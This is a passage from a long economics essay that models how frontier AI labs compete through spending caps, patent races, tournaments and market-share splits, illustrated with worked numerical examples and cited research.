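| Weaker lab spends | 22.2 | 25 | 45 |
| Total spending | 66.7 | 75 | 90 |
| Stronger lab wins | 67% | 75% | 50% |
| Stronger lab's profit | 88.9 | 100 | 55 |
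| Weaker lab's profit | 11.1 | 0 | 5 |

In this example, any cap between $37.5 billion and $50 billion raises total spending. A lower cap reduces it, and a cap between $50 billion and $100 billion leaves the average total unchanged. If the labs are equal, no cap raises average spending, because there is no weaker lab to encourage. A low cap can also lead more labs to compete. If a third lab valued winning at $90 billion, all three would spend the maximum under a cap of $29 billion, for a total of $87 billion. Che and Gale suggest that limits on research budgets could have the same effect and make innovations arrive sooner.

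However, this result depends on how ties are broken, because both labs spend the same amount under the cap. If customers preferred the stronger lab's model in 70% of ties, the weaker lab's chance of winning would be worth only $30 billion, so it wouldn't spend $45 billion. Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, found that different ways of breaking ties lead to different equilibria.

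A government also has to choose the cap without knowing exactly how much each lab stands to gain. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* concludes that a lower cap may raise spending in a particular case but always reduces expected total spending.

Real caps are also often flexible. Kaplan and Wettstein, in a comment also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, considered limits that competitors can exceed by paying extra, like the luxury taxes that some American sports leagues charge on high payrolls. If labs were fined one dollar for each dollar they spent on training above $45 billion, a lab willing to spend $100 billion in total could put only $72.5 billion into training and would pay the other $27.5 billion as a fine. The lab willing to spend more in total still wins, so the labs choose the same total outlays as before, which average $75 billion combined. Less of that money goes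 to training, and the stronger lab still wins three times out of four.

Che and Gale (2006), in a reply also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, accepted this but pointed out that it assumes both competitors have the same costs. A flexible cap can still raise total costs if it hits the stronger competitor harder. A limit on computing power, for instance, might do so if the leading lab relied more on chips and its rival more on researchers. So whether a cap raises total costs depends more on whether it narrows the gap between the labs than on how strictly the government enforces it.

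### Bidding in the open

People sometimes confuse the all-pay auction with the dollar auction, a party game that Shubik (1971) described in *The Dollar Auction game*. An auctioneer offers a dollar to the highest bidder, but the losers also pay their last bids. Everyone hears the bids, which rise in steps of, say, five cents, and anyone can raise at any time.

Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) gives the example of a player who has bid 95 cents when a rival bids a dollar. Quitting would cost the player 95 cents, while winning the dollar with a bid of $1.05 would cost only five cents, so the player raises. The rival then faces the same choice. Both have good reason to ignore the money they can't get back, but together they can end up paying far more than a dollar.

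Shubik thought that this would make the bids add up to more than the prize on average. In *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) worked out the equilibria of the original game and found that the average total never exceeds the prize if the bidders are rational. In one equilibrium, somebody bids five cents and nobody answers, because a second bid would start an expensive bidding war. In others, the bidders together spend the full dollar on average.

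Once two bidders are fighting, the one who is behind can raise with a probability of 90%. Each raise costs ten cents and has a one-in-ten chance of ending the fight and winning the dollar, so it breaks even on average. From bids of ten and five cents, there is about a 39% chance that the two bids will eventually total more than a dollar, and a 14% chance that the higher bid alone will. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that the escalation seen in classrooms may come from players failing to coordinate on a cheaper equilibrium, though psychology could well play a part.

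In a sealed all-pay auction, no rational lab spends more than the prize is worth to it. In an open one, it might, because it commits the money in stages, and each new stage can be worth paying for when the earlier money can't be recovered. AI labs announce data centers, watch their rivals respond and then raise more money, so their race has features of both auctions. If a lab's total spending over several years exceeded any plausible value of the prize, the spending could have been foolish from the start, or the lab could have made a series of reasonable decisions and been unlucky in how long its rival kept going.

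## Patent races, in which the first to finish wins

In a patent race, spending speeds up a discovery, and the first firm to make it takes the whole prize. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, developed the standard model. It includes time, unlike a proportional contest or an all-pay auction, so economists can use it to study how competition changes the date of a discovery as well as its cost.

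### What a budget buys

Each lab pays a lump sum *x* at the start. This buys a hazard rate *h*(*x*), the chance per unit of time that the lab makes the discovery, given that it hasn't made it yet. A hazard rate of 0.7 a year means about a 6% chance in any month and an average wait of 1/0.7, or 1.4 years. The rate stays the same, so a lab that has searched for a year without success is no closer to the discovery than it was on the first day. This describes training poorly, because progress in training accumulates. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* instead makes the hazard rate depend on a firm's experience.

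Let *H* be the sum of all the labs' hazard rates. The chance that nobody has made the discovery by time *t* is *e*^(−*Ht*). If *V* is the value of the prize on the day of discovery and *ρ* is the discount rate, a prize collected at time *t* is worth *Ve*^(−*ρt*) today. Adding up over every date on which lab *i* might come first gives an expected profit of

*h*(*x*ᵢ)*V* / (*ρ* + *H*) − *x*ᵢ.

If the discount rate *ρ* were zero, the lab's chance of winning would be its share of the total hazard rate. Jensen (2015), in *Existence, Uniqueness, and Comparative Statics in Contests*, compares discounting to the house in a casino. It acts like an extra contestant with hazard rate *ρ* that keeps the prize if it wins.

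One more dollar raises the lab's hazard rate by *h*′(*x*ᵢ), the slope of *h*. The lab should keep spending until its last dollar brings back exactly a dollar:

*h*′(*x*ᵢ)*V*(*ρ* + *H* − *h*(*x*ᵢ)) / (*ρ* + *H*)² = 1.

Suppose the prize *V* is $400 billion, a budget of *x* billion dollars buys a hazard rate of 0.1√*x* per year, and the labs are patient enough that *ρ* can be ignored. With *n* identical labs, the condition then reduces to *x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/(2*n*²), which gives these results, with money in billions of dollars.

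| Labs | Each spends | Total spending | Average wait in years | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.71 | 150 |
| 3 | 44.4 | 133.3 | 0.50 | 88.9 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 150 | 0.41 | 62.5 |
| 10 | 18 | 180 | 0.24 | 22 |

Going from two labs to four cuts each lab's budget by a quarter, yet the discovery comes more than three months sooner. This is partly because total spending rises by half and partly because each lab has diminishing returns. Even if four labs together spent only the $100 billion that two labs do, the average wait would fall to 0.5 years, because four budgets of $25 billion produce a higher total hazard rate than two of $50 billion.

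That second effect could easily reverse in AI. A frontier training run needs a lot of computing power in one place, and splitting the same chips among more labs might leave none of them with enough. Loury allowed for this by letting returns increase at first and diminish later. Under that assumption, labs keep entering until none expects a profit, and each ends up smaller than the size at which a dollar buys the most progress. If returns diminish throughout, as in the table, labs still expect some profit at any finite number of entrants.

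Ignoring the discount rate makes little difference when the wait is this short. At 10% a year, two labs spend $49.8 billion each and four spend $36.5 billion each. The rate matters much more for a lab with no rivals. At 10%, a lone lab spends only $27 billion and waits 1.9 years on average, so it nearly doubles its budget when a first rival enters. Jensen proves more generally that when another lab enters, a lab spends more if it has at least an even chance against all its existing rivals and the house combined, and less otherwise.

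### Paying as the race goes on

Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reworking also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed how the labs pay. After a fixed cost at the start, each lab spends *x* per year and stops as soon as anybody makes the discovery. Leaving out the fixed cost, its expected profit is

*W* = (*h*(*x*ᵢ)*V* − *x*ᵢ) / (*ρ* + *H*).

The condition for the best budget can be rearranged into

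*h*′(*x*ᵢ)(*V* − *W*) = 1.

A lab that makes the discovery today collects *V*, but it gives up *W*, the value of still being in the race. More rivals make *W* smaller, which raises the net gain from making the discovery, *V* − *W*, so each lab spends faster.

For example, suppose a lab that spends *x* billion dollars a year has a hazard rate of 0.05√*x*, and keep the $400 billion prize and the patient labs. With two labs, each spends $44.4 billion a year and the race lasts 1.5 years on average. With four labs, each spends $73.5 billion a year and the race lasts about seven months on average. Each lab therefore spends more when it has more rivals, which is the opposite of Loury's result.

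The disagreement is limited to spending per year, however, which companies report in their accounts. The race with four labs ends so much sooner that each lab's average spending over the whole race falls from $66.7 billion to $42.9 billion. In both examples, then, extra rivals reduce what each lab pays per discovery and increase what the labs pay in total. A lab whose annual training budget jumps when a new rival appears may still be paying less for each discovery.

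The fixed cost doesn't affect how fast a lab spends once it has entered, but it limits how many labs enter. Before paying the fixed cost, each lab expects $57.1 billion if four labs enter and $44.4 billion if five do. If the fixed cost is $50 billion, at most four labs can enter profitably.

### Chips bought ahead or rented by the month

Which version fits an AI lab's spending depends on whether the lab can stop paying once a rival has won. It can usually stop paying wages and renting computing power by the month reasonably soon, so those costs fit Lee and Wilde's version. A multi-year rental contract that the lab cannot cancel is closer to Loury's lump sum, even if the lab pays monthly.

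Spending on a single model is probably better described as paying as you go than as a lump sum, even if the lab bought its chips in advance. One training run uses up only a small part of the chips' value, and a lab that lost the race could use them for other work. The data centers do count as a large fixed cost when a company decides whether to become a frontier lab at all.

Labs also usually finish their own model after a rival releases a better one, so they save less by losing than Lee and Wilde's formula implies.

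### Winning what a rival would have found anyway

Suppose a lab makes the discovery today, six months before its rival would have, and wins $400 billion. If the prize includes the discovery's full value to society, society gains only from having the discovery six months sooner, which is worth $19.5 billion at a 10% discount rate. The other $380.5 billion is business stealing, because the lab gains it only at its rival's expense.

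Labs may also spend too little, because the winner usually can't capture the full value of the discovery. Customers may gain more than they pay, and other researchers may learn from the result. Let *S* be the discovery's total value to society. An extra dollar of research then brings society a return of

*h*′(*x*ᵢ)*Sρ* / (*ρ* + *H*)².

The lab's own return has *V*(*ρ* + its rivals' combined hazard rate) where society's has *Sρ*. The labs therefore spend too much whenever

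*S*/*V* < 1 + (rivals' combined hazard rate)/*ρ*.

With two labs paying up front and a 10% discount rate, the right-hand side is about 8, so a $400 billion prize draws too little spending only if the discovery is worth more than $3.2 trillion to society. If the discovery is worth only $400 billion, it would be best for society if each lab spent $11.3 billion instead of $49.8 billion, and the wait was a year and a half instead of eight and a half months.

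The threshold is so high because the rival would probably make the discovery soon anyway, and society loses only 10% of the discovery's value for each year of delay. If the rival had a hazard rate of 0.05, an average wait of 20 years, the threshold would be 1.5. Business stealing is therefore a stronger objection to racing for something several labs are about to achieve than to long-term research nobody else would do soon.

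Loury found that, if the prize equals the social value, each lab spends too much and free entry brings in too many labs. Both conclusions also hold in Lee and Wilde's version. *Search Contests* (2026) models each firm's search as a series of independent random draws, and also finds that free entry would bring in more firms than the two a planner would want.

How much an extra lab adds also depends on whether it tries something new. *Patent races* (Belleflamme, 2014) contrasts scarce ideas with ideas that someone else would probably have had anyway. A race can make success more likely when inventors approach a problem differently, but it mostly duplicates work when they all follow the same approach. Loury's formula treats each lab's luck as independent of the others'. If the labs use similar methods and get stuck on the same problems, the formula overstates how much sooner a race among four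 labs will end than a race between two. Belleflamme also notes that there is little empirical work on patent races, partly because real ones are hard to identify.

### Choosing how risky the research is

In the models so far, labs choose only how much to spend. Real labs also choose between safe methods and long shots, and a race can distort that choice even when budgets are fixed.

Suppose two labs are competing for a $400 billion prize that equals the discovery's social value. A safe method takes one year for certain. A risky method costs the same and has a 40% chance of taking six months and a 60% chance of taking two years. Society would benefit most if the labs used different methods, because the safe one guarantees a result within a year and the risky one might produce it sooner. At a 10% discount rate, this would be worth $7.4 billion more than having both labs use the safe method.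 But a lab that switched to the risky method would cut its own chance of winning from 50% to 40%, so both labs use the safe method.

If the risky method had a 60% chance of working, both labs would choose it. There would then be a 16% chance that both failed and society waited two years for something it could have had in one. Either way, both labs choose the same method when society would be better off if they chose different ones.

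Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that a market can produce research that is too fast and takes too few risks, as in the 40% case. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation*, studied two firms that can switch between a traditional method and an innovative one as they learn whether the innovative one is good. The firms make the same choices as a cartel would if and only if they are equally able to exploit a good innovative method. So competition doesn't necessarily distort the choice of method, but labs with different staff and chips would find that condition hard to meet.

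Whitmeyer's *Distributional Competition* (2026) lets each firm choose its chance of success by each date, including some chance of never succeeding. A firm could choose a steady project, a gamble on an early breakthrough or anything in between, and it pays more to make success likely sooner. Making success more likely by March also makes it more likely by every later date, so each further speed-up can cost more than the last.

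Even so, Whitmeyer proves that the firms hurry too much, again because of business stealing. By any given date, each firm is at least as likely to have succeeded as it would be under the pattern a planner would choose for all of them.

The proof covers a wide range of research technologies, so its finding that research is too fast is much more robust than one based on a particular formula for *h*. But the prize in Whitmeyer's model equals the discovery's social value, so there is no uncaptured benefit that would slow research down. The planner must also give every firm the same pattern and can't assign the safe method to one lab and the risky one to another. The result leaves open whether labs take too many risks or too few.

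### When a patent race is the same as a Tullock contest

If the labs are patient and *h* = 0.1√*x*, lab *i* wins with probability √*x*ᵢ divided by the sum of √*x* over all the labs. This is Tullock's formula with decisiveness *r* = 0.5, and the budgets in the table are the same as in the matching proportional contest.

Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, proved a general version of this equivalence. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2013), in *Strategically Equivalent Contests*, explain that Baye and Hoppe call two games equivalent if they have the same expected payoff functions. Players in equivalent games choose the same budgets and expect the same profits, so economists can apply results from one to the other. For example, Hinnosaar's findings about labs that see one another's budgets also apply to patent races between patient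 firms.

Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, set out the conditions. For a patent race, the discount rate must approach zero, the hazard rate must be *x*ʳ with *r* no greater than 1, and the prize must be no greater than *n*²/(*n* − 1). The limit on the prize keeps the equilibrium hazard rate between 0 and 1, as Baye and Hoppe assumed. Whether a prize meets this limit depends on the unit of money. In units of $100 billion, the example has a hazard rate of √*x* and a prize of 4. The limit is 4 for two labs and 5.33 for four, so both cases qualify.

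Baye and Hoppe also covered innovation tournaments, in which the best idea wins instead of the first. Each firm pays for experiments, each experiment produces an idea of random value, and the firm with the most valuable idea wins the market. Every experiment is equally likely to produce the best idea, so a firm that runs 30 of the 50 experiments wins 60% of the time. This is the basic proportional contest with *r* = 1, except that firms can only buy whole experiments and the prize grows as they run more. For example, if an idea is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, the best of ten is worth 0.91 on average and the best of twenty 0.95. Baye and Hoppe showed that a suitable change to the distribution of idea values can make the prize fixed.

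This result gives the proportional contest a firmer basis in research than its origins in lobbying might suggest, but only when the contest isn't too decisive. Because *r* can't exceed 1, the theorem doesn't cover the contests in which four labs spend 97.5% of the prize, let alone the all-pay auction. It also doesn't cover Lee and Wilde's pay-as-you-go race. A Tullock contest doesn't model timing, so two equivalent games can have the same budgets even though spending brings results sooner in only one of them.

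### Racing without a patent

Parchomovsky (2000), in *Publish or perish*, criticizes the race model for assuming that the second inventor accepts defeat and quietly disappears. A patent might make that happen by barring the runner-up from the market, but no patent stops the second lab to train a comparable AI model from selling it.

Weak patents needn't slow progress. Bessen and Maskin point out that software, computers and semiconductors were among the most innovative industries of recent decades, despite historically weak patent protection and rapid imitation. But weak patents do change what the labs are racing for. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2012) models imperfect patent protection, where the loser also receives something. If the $400 billion in the up-front race goes $300 billion to the winner and $100 billion to the loser, two patient labs compete only for the difference and spend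 $25 billion each instead of $50 billion.

The loser's reward can also change how labs respond to one another. In a pay-as-you-go race, a lab normally speeds up when it faces a faster rival, because the rival lowers the value of staying in the race. But if imitation is cheap and the discovery would otherwise be a long way off, coming second may be worth more than continuing the race. A faster rival then benefits the lab, which can cut its own spending and wait to copy the result.

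Without a patent, the prize for finishing first is mostly the extra profit a lab earns until others copy its model. The finish line is also less clear, since a lab can release a weaker model early or train longer for a better one. The patent-race model probably fits AI labs best when being first brings a lasting advantage without legal protection, as it might if a breakthrough sped up the winner's later research.

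Parchomovsky was interested in a move that the race model leaves out, in which a firm publishes its findings to stop a competitor from getting the patent. A trailing AI lab can do something similar by giving away a model nearly as good as the leader's. This makes the prize smaller by limiting what the leader can charge, though it doesn't win the prize for the trailing lab.

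## Tournaments and market share: what first place is worth over second

Tournament models can include a prize for second place, which suits AI because the runner-up can usually still sell its model. Spending then depends on the prize gap, the difference in value between finishing first and second.

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, used the idea to explain executive pay. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of a promotion to president, even though the person's skills have not tripled. Lazear and Rosen treated the president's salary as a prize that gets people in more junior jobs to invest in their skills.

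In their model, two workers each choose how much skill to build up. A worker's output is skill plus luck. The worker with the higher output gets *W*₁ and the other gets *W*₂. A little extra skill changes the result only if the contest would otherwise have been very close. Let *g*(0) be the density at zero of the difference in the two workers' luck, which measures how likely a near tie is when they are equally skilled. Each worker keeps investing until

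cost of one more unit of skill = (*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g*(0).

Only the gap between the prizes appears in this condition. Adding $1 million to both prizes changes nobody's effort, though it may persuade more people to enter. More luck makes near ties rarer and so reduces effort. But Lazear and Rosen found that their equilibrium exists only with a fair amount of luck. With too little luck, the workers are in much the same position as labs in an all-pay auction, where no pair of fixed budgets is stable.

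Luck that affects everyone equally doesn't change the ranking. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* shows that an employer gains most from paying by rank when luck is of this kind. In AI, a faster chip that every lab can buy would improve all their models without changing which one was best.

Employers in Lazear and Rosen's model choose the prize gap, and competition for workers pushes them towards the efficient one. In AI, the gap depends on how customers respond to a better model, and nobody chooses it, so there's no reason to expect it to be efficient.

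### From scaling laws to a training budget

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses scaling laws, which link computing power to model quality, to work out how much a lab should spend on training, but it assumes the lab has a monopoly. The derivation below is original and not a published result. It adds a rival by combining a simple scaling law with Lazear and Rosen's tournament model.

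Suppose a lab that spends *x* on training gets a model with capability

*a* ln(*x*) + luck.

The logarithm means that every doubling of the budget adds the same amount of capability, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The constant *a* measures how much capability a given percentage increase buys. One more dollar adds *a*/*x*. If two labs spend the same, that dollar raises the chance of winning by *g*(0) × *a*/*x*, and the lab should keep spending until this extra chance is worth exactly a dollar:

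*x* = *a* × *g*(0) × prize gap.

Now suppose that the difference in the labs' luck has a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, with scale *s*. Lab 1 then wins with probability

*x*₁^(*a*/*s*) / (*x*₁^(*a*/*s*) + *x*₂^(*a*/*s*)).

This is Tullock's formula, with decisiveness *r* = *a*/*s*. Since *g*(0) is 1/(4*s*), each lab spends *r*/4 of the prize gap. Normally distributed luck with the same spread would make the budgets about 12% smaller, so the amount of luck matters much more than the shape of its distribution. The formula also extends to three or more labs if each lab's luck follows a Gumbel distribution. This distribution describes the best of many attempts, so it is a fair model of a lab that runs many experiments and keeps the best result.

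For example, suppose that doubling a budget adds 5 points to a model's score on some test, that *r* is 1 and that the prize gap is $120 billion. Luck alone would then typically put two equally funded labs about 13 points apart. Each lab spends $30 billion. At that level, another $1 billion adds only a quarter of a point to the score, but that raises the lab's chance of winning by 0.83 percentage points, which is worth $1 billion (0.83% of $120 billion).

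Labs may therefore spend very heavily on computing power even when its returns are diminishing. A small improvement is worth buying if it's likely enough to change who comes first and coming first pays enough. If the effect of luck were half as large, *r* would be 2 and each lab would spend $60 billion, even though a dollar would buy no more capability than before.

In an early 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that the same kind of returns lead a lab to put a substantial fraction of its business into training, neither 5% nor 95%. In the derivation, the budget is also a fixed fraction of what is at stake, but the size of that fraction depends on luck as well as on the scaling law.

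The first assumption is probably the weakest. Scaling laws mainly cover compute and data, but a training budget also pays for staff. Scaling laws also predict a model's training error better than they predict which model customers will prefer. I trust the formula more for showing what drives spending than for estimating *r*.

### How the split changes spending

Suppose two labs compete in a market that will yield profits with a present value of $300 billion before training costs, and that *r* is 1. The table shows how their budgets depend on how first and second place split that profit. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

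| Split | Prize gap | Each spends | Total as a share of the market | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 300 | 75 | 50% | 75 |
| 90/10 | 240 | 60 | 40% | 90 |
| 80/20 | 180 | 45 | 30% | 105 |
| 70/30 | 120 | 30 | 20% | 120 |
| 60/40 | 60 | 15 | 10% | 135 |

With a 70/30 split, the winner gets more than twice as much as the loser, but each lab spends only $30 billion, compared with $75 billion if the winner takes all. A forecaster who assumed that the winner takes all would therefore overestimate training budgets by a factor of 2.5.

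The level of the prizes still affects who takes part. If first and second place were each worth $50 billion more, the two labs would spend the same as before and keep the extra money, but a third company would have more reason to enter.

With three labs, spending also depends on which of the losers gets the money. If the winner takes the whole $300 billion, each lab spends $66.7 billion. Assuming Gumbel luck, moving $30 billion from first place to second cuts each lab's budget by $5 billion, while moving it to third cuts each budget by $15 billion. The second cut is larger because a lab can come third without beating anyone, but has to beat another lab to come second. Customers who would stay with even the worst of the three labs therefore reduce spending the most.

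### Why a larger market may not bring more labs

A market can grow without attracting more labs. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained that some industries stay concentrated however large they become because companies in them can attract customers by sinking more money into their products.

If it can't, every company pays the same entry cost and the number of companies grows with the market. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, give Sutton's formula for this case under simple assumptions about demand and pricing:

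number of companies = √(market size / entry cost).

If buyers reward quality, companies in a large enough market start to outspend one another on research or advertising, so entry becomes more expensive as the market grows. Economists call such spending an endogenous sunk cost because companies choose how much to spend. Without this spending, a market four times as large would have room for twice as many companies.

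In Ford and Stern's worked example, entry costs 101 and the spending race begins once customers spend about 1,000 in total. Their equations imply that three companies can survive at that size. If the market grew to 10,000, nine could survive if quality made no difference, but only two could if buyers rewarded quality. Each of those two would spend about 1,200, 12 times as much as before. Customers would still be better off by Ford and Stern's measure, because quality would rise by more than price.

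Tullock's formula behaves similarly when *r* is greater than 1. At *r* = 1.3, for example, the limit is four labs, however large the prize.

*Product Quality and Market Size* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2002) compares newspapers with restaurants. A newspaper's reporting costs the same however many copies it sells, so a good paper can cut its price and take readers from a worse one. A good restaurant has to spend more on every meal, so cheap restaurants can still compete. The average American metropolitan area had about three daily newspapers and more than 470 restaurants. Only New York had three major metropolitan dailies. Larger cities also had a wider range of restaurant quality, as Berry and Waldfogel expected.

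A lab pays to train an AI model once and can then serve any number of customers, much as a newspaper pays once for its reporting. But a better model may also need more computing power for each answer, especially if it works through a problem at length first. That makes AI a little like the restaurant business, where better meals cost more to make, and leaves room for cheaper, weaker models.

Sutton's evidence came from food and drink markets, where the main endogenous sunk cost was advertising. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found support for most of the theory's predictions in other data. Sutton later extended the theory to research, using a parameter called alpha, which Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations* describes as the extent to which a firm can benefit from its research spending. Alpha is probably high for a general-purpose AI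 model, because one training budget can improve it at coding, translation and legal work.

### How customers divide their business

Some of the best public data on business customers come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of AI models through a single connection. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) measured its traffic in tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. During 2025, the largest lab had between 25% and 50% of usage and the second-largest had between 15% and 30%, so usage was not winner-take-all.

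The leader also kept changing. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, and Google's passed 40% by midyear. In late August, xAI took a large share from both with its coding model Grok Code Fast 1. The ten most popular models in December had about 60% of all usage, and none existed in February. A 2026 version of the study by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis again reports frequent turnover and no single model that dominates across uses.

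Individual uses are much more concentrated than the market as a whole. Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of companies' percentage market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and 5,000 for two equal companies. Demirer and colleagues found values between 3,000 and 5,000 for many uses, including programming, health and marketing, and nearly 8,000 for translation.

Labs don't necessarily spend less when each of them wins some uses and loses others. Suppose the $300 billion market consists of ten uses worth $30 billion each, and the lab with the better model for a use wins all of it. A single training budget improves a lab's chances in all ten. With *r* = 1, each of two labs still spends $75 billion, the same as if there were one large prize. On average each wins five uses, so their overall market shares look even.

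Lasting specialties reduce spending. If each lab had an advantage in five uses that gave it an 80% chance of winning each of them when budgets were equal, each lab would spend $48 billion. It would probably win its own five uses and lose the other five, so extra spending would change fewer results.

Both cases produce roughly equal market shares overall, so we can't distinguish them by market share alone. Turnover is better evidence. Programmers on OpenRouter widely preferred Anthropic's models until Grok Code Fast 1 arrived, which suggests that a lab could lose even an established specialty to a competitor.

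OpenRouter's figures probably overstate how easily customers switch, though. The service exists to make switching easy, its users are disproportionately start-ups, and its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT directly. Fideres' *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script* reports that in 2025 OpenAI kept a high share of consumer use, while Anthropic led in code generation and had overtaken OpenAI among businesses that connect models to their own software.

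New models don't always take customers from rivals. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that it replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one and barely affected other labs' leading models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed mostly to add new usage. The study looked at only about 20 days on either side of each release, so it would have missed customers who took longer to switch. If Anthropic had released nothing, it might also have lost many of its customers later.

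### Customers who use several models

If customers spread their work among several labs, the runner-up keeps more of the market and the gap between first and second prize shrinks. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute cites a survey in which most respondents also used more than one AI product. *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper from an economic consultancy, suggests that businesses do this because they're wary of lock-in. It also argues that the feedback from user data that helped concentrate search and social media is largely absent in AI.

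Usage records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, by contrast, suggest that most firms rely mainly on one model. The share of firms using more than one rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still sent more than 90% of their usage to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. Even these figures may overstate how much firms spread their business among labs. Azure's widely used models at the time came almost entirely from OpenAI, so a firm using two models may well have had only one supplier.

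A customer that tests several models and gives nearly all its work to the best one makes first place more valuable. The share of the customer's spending that moves when the ranking changes is therefore a better guide to the prize gap than the number of models the customer has tried.

### Why sales can hide the gap in profit

The prize gap is a difference in profit, and two labs with similar sales can have very different profits. Suppose the leader has 60% of revenue and keeps half of it as profit before training costs, while the runner-up has 40% and keeps a tenth because it must compete on price. The leader then gets 88% of the profit. In a market with $300 billion of profit and *r* = 1, each lab would spend about $57 billion. Using the 60/40 revenue split as the profit split would give only $15 billion.

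As Patel put it to Amodei, a lab's margin depends on how good the alternative is. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* likened competition among AI labs to Bertrand competition, in which companies with interchangeable products cut prices until they barely cover the cost of serving each customer. Then only a lab with a clearly better model makes much profit.

Demirer and colleagues' price data support only part of this account. The lowest price for a model of GPT-4's quality fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, so a lab that stopped improving its models would soon have had little to charge for. But customers don't treat models with similar test scores as interchangeable. Open models, which anyone can download and run, cost almost 90% less than closed ones with the same scores, yet their share of OpenRouter usage peaked at about 45% in August 2025 and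 fell back to 25% by December.

Even companies selling access to the same open model kept customers when they charged more. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a seller that cut its price by 1% gained only about 1.1% more usage, whereas in textbook Bertrand competition it would have taken the whole market. OpenRouter chooses the seller for some customers, which may affect the estimate, but speed and reliability evidently matter as well as price.

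Many customers also don't need the best model. At the end of 2025, about 90% of OpenRouter's usage went to models that scored below 0.6 on an index where the best scored above 0.7. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, predicts that cheap open models will attract customers who place a low value on AI, while those who value it most stay with premium models. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) compares this split to the market for luxury cars. In its scenario, only a minority of customers pay for frontier models, and the industry gets into trouble if investors have financed it as though everyone would.

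If only a third of the profit in a $300 billion market depended on having a frontier model, the prize would be smaller, and two labs in a winner-take-all contest would each spend $25 billion instead of $75 billion. The total market is easier to estimate than that fraction. The analyst Azeem Azhar, in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript* of an interview, put spending on generative AI outside China at $110 billion for the year to June 2026. That figure includes money paid to companies that build products on other labs' models, and it doesn't show how much of the spending needed the best model available.

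### Scale and lock-in

The cost of training could still concentrate the market. *Concentrating Intelligence* identifies large economies of scale, because a lab with more customers has a lower training cost per customer. It also considers the risk that the market will tip towards a few firms. But economies of scale alone needn't raise spending. If the market had already tipped so far that a challenger had little chance, the leader wouldn't need to spend much to stay ahead.

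Lock-in is harder to assess. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025) argues that businesses spend months connecting a model to their systems, sign multi-year contracts and write instructions suited to that model. It compares the likely outcome to Google's position in search, where few people switched although switching took only a click. But its main scenario assumes that AI capabilities will level off, and they have kept rising. A business has more reason to switch when a new model can do work that its current one can't.

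Lock-in raises the prize while customers are still choosing a lab and lowers it once they have chosen. A new customer who will stay for ten years is worth more than one who may leave next month. But if two labs had each locked in a quarter of the $300 billion market, only $150 billion would be left to compete for, and each lab's winner-take-all budget would fall from $75 billion to $37.5 billion. Heavy spending now could therefore be a sign that labs expect customers to be loyal later, even if those customers switch often today.

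### Three or four profitable labs

Amodei expects AI to end up with three or four main companies, as cloud computing has, because entering the market takes so much money and skill. He described this as a Cournot equilibrium, in which each of a few companies decides how much to supply and the price stays above the cost of serving customers. He also thinks AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, which should help protect profit margins.

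Patel objected that three leading labs already existed and none was making a profit. Amodei replied that each model earns back more than it cost to train, but that a lab loses money because it's already paying for a much larger successor. He predicted that labs will become profitable once training costs stop growing so quickly.

Amodei has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Ford and Stern's example, which also assumes Cournot competition, somewhat supports it. When two companies share a market where customers spend 10,000, half of that spending is margin. Each company earns a margin of 2,500, spends about 1,200 of it on quality and keeps about 1,300. A third company would lose money by entering.

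But a high margin doesn't guarantee a profit. Economists often simplify such models by allowing fractions of a company, so that entry continues until profits are zero. In this example that happens at about 2.7 companies. Margins are still 38% of sales, but spending on quality uses up the whole margin. Amodei's forecast therefore depends less on Cournot competition than on potential rivals deciding to stay out. He argued that someone with $100 billion to spend would hesitate to enter, since the money wouldn't guarantee the necessary skills and a new rival would push margins down. Those risks should deter a start-up more than Alphabet or Meta, which can pay for repeated attempts out of their other businesses.

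## First-mover advantage: head starts, pre-emption and discouraged followers

A company may also stay out of a race because it's already behind. In a sealed all-pay auction, a head start is worth what the rival would have to spend to match it. When labs can watch each other's progress and respond, a much smaller lead can be worth far more, because the rival may give up. Spending early to make a rival give up is called pre-emption.

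### When a day's lead is enough

Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983) described the extreme case in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. In their model, a lab's chance of making a discovery rises with the time it has spent on research, and neither of the two labs can work faster than the other. The prize is large enough for one lab to pursue profitably, but too small for both if neither ever quits.

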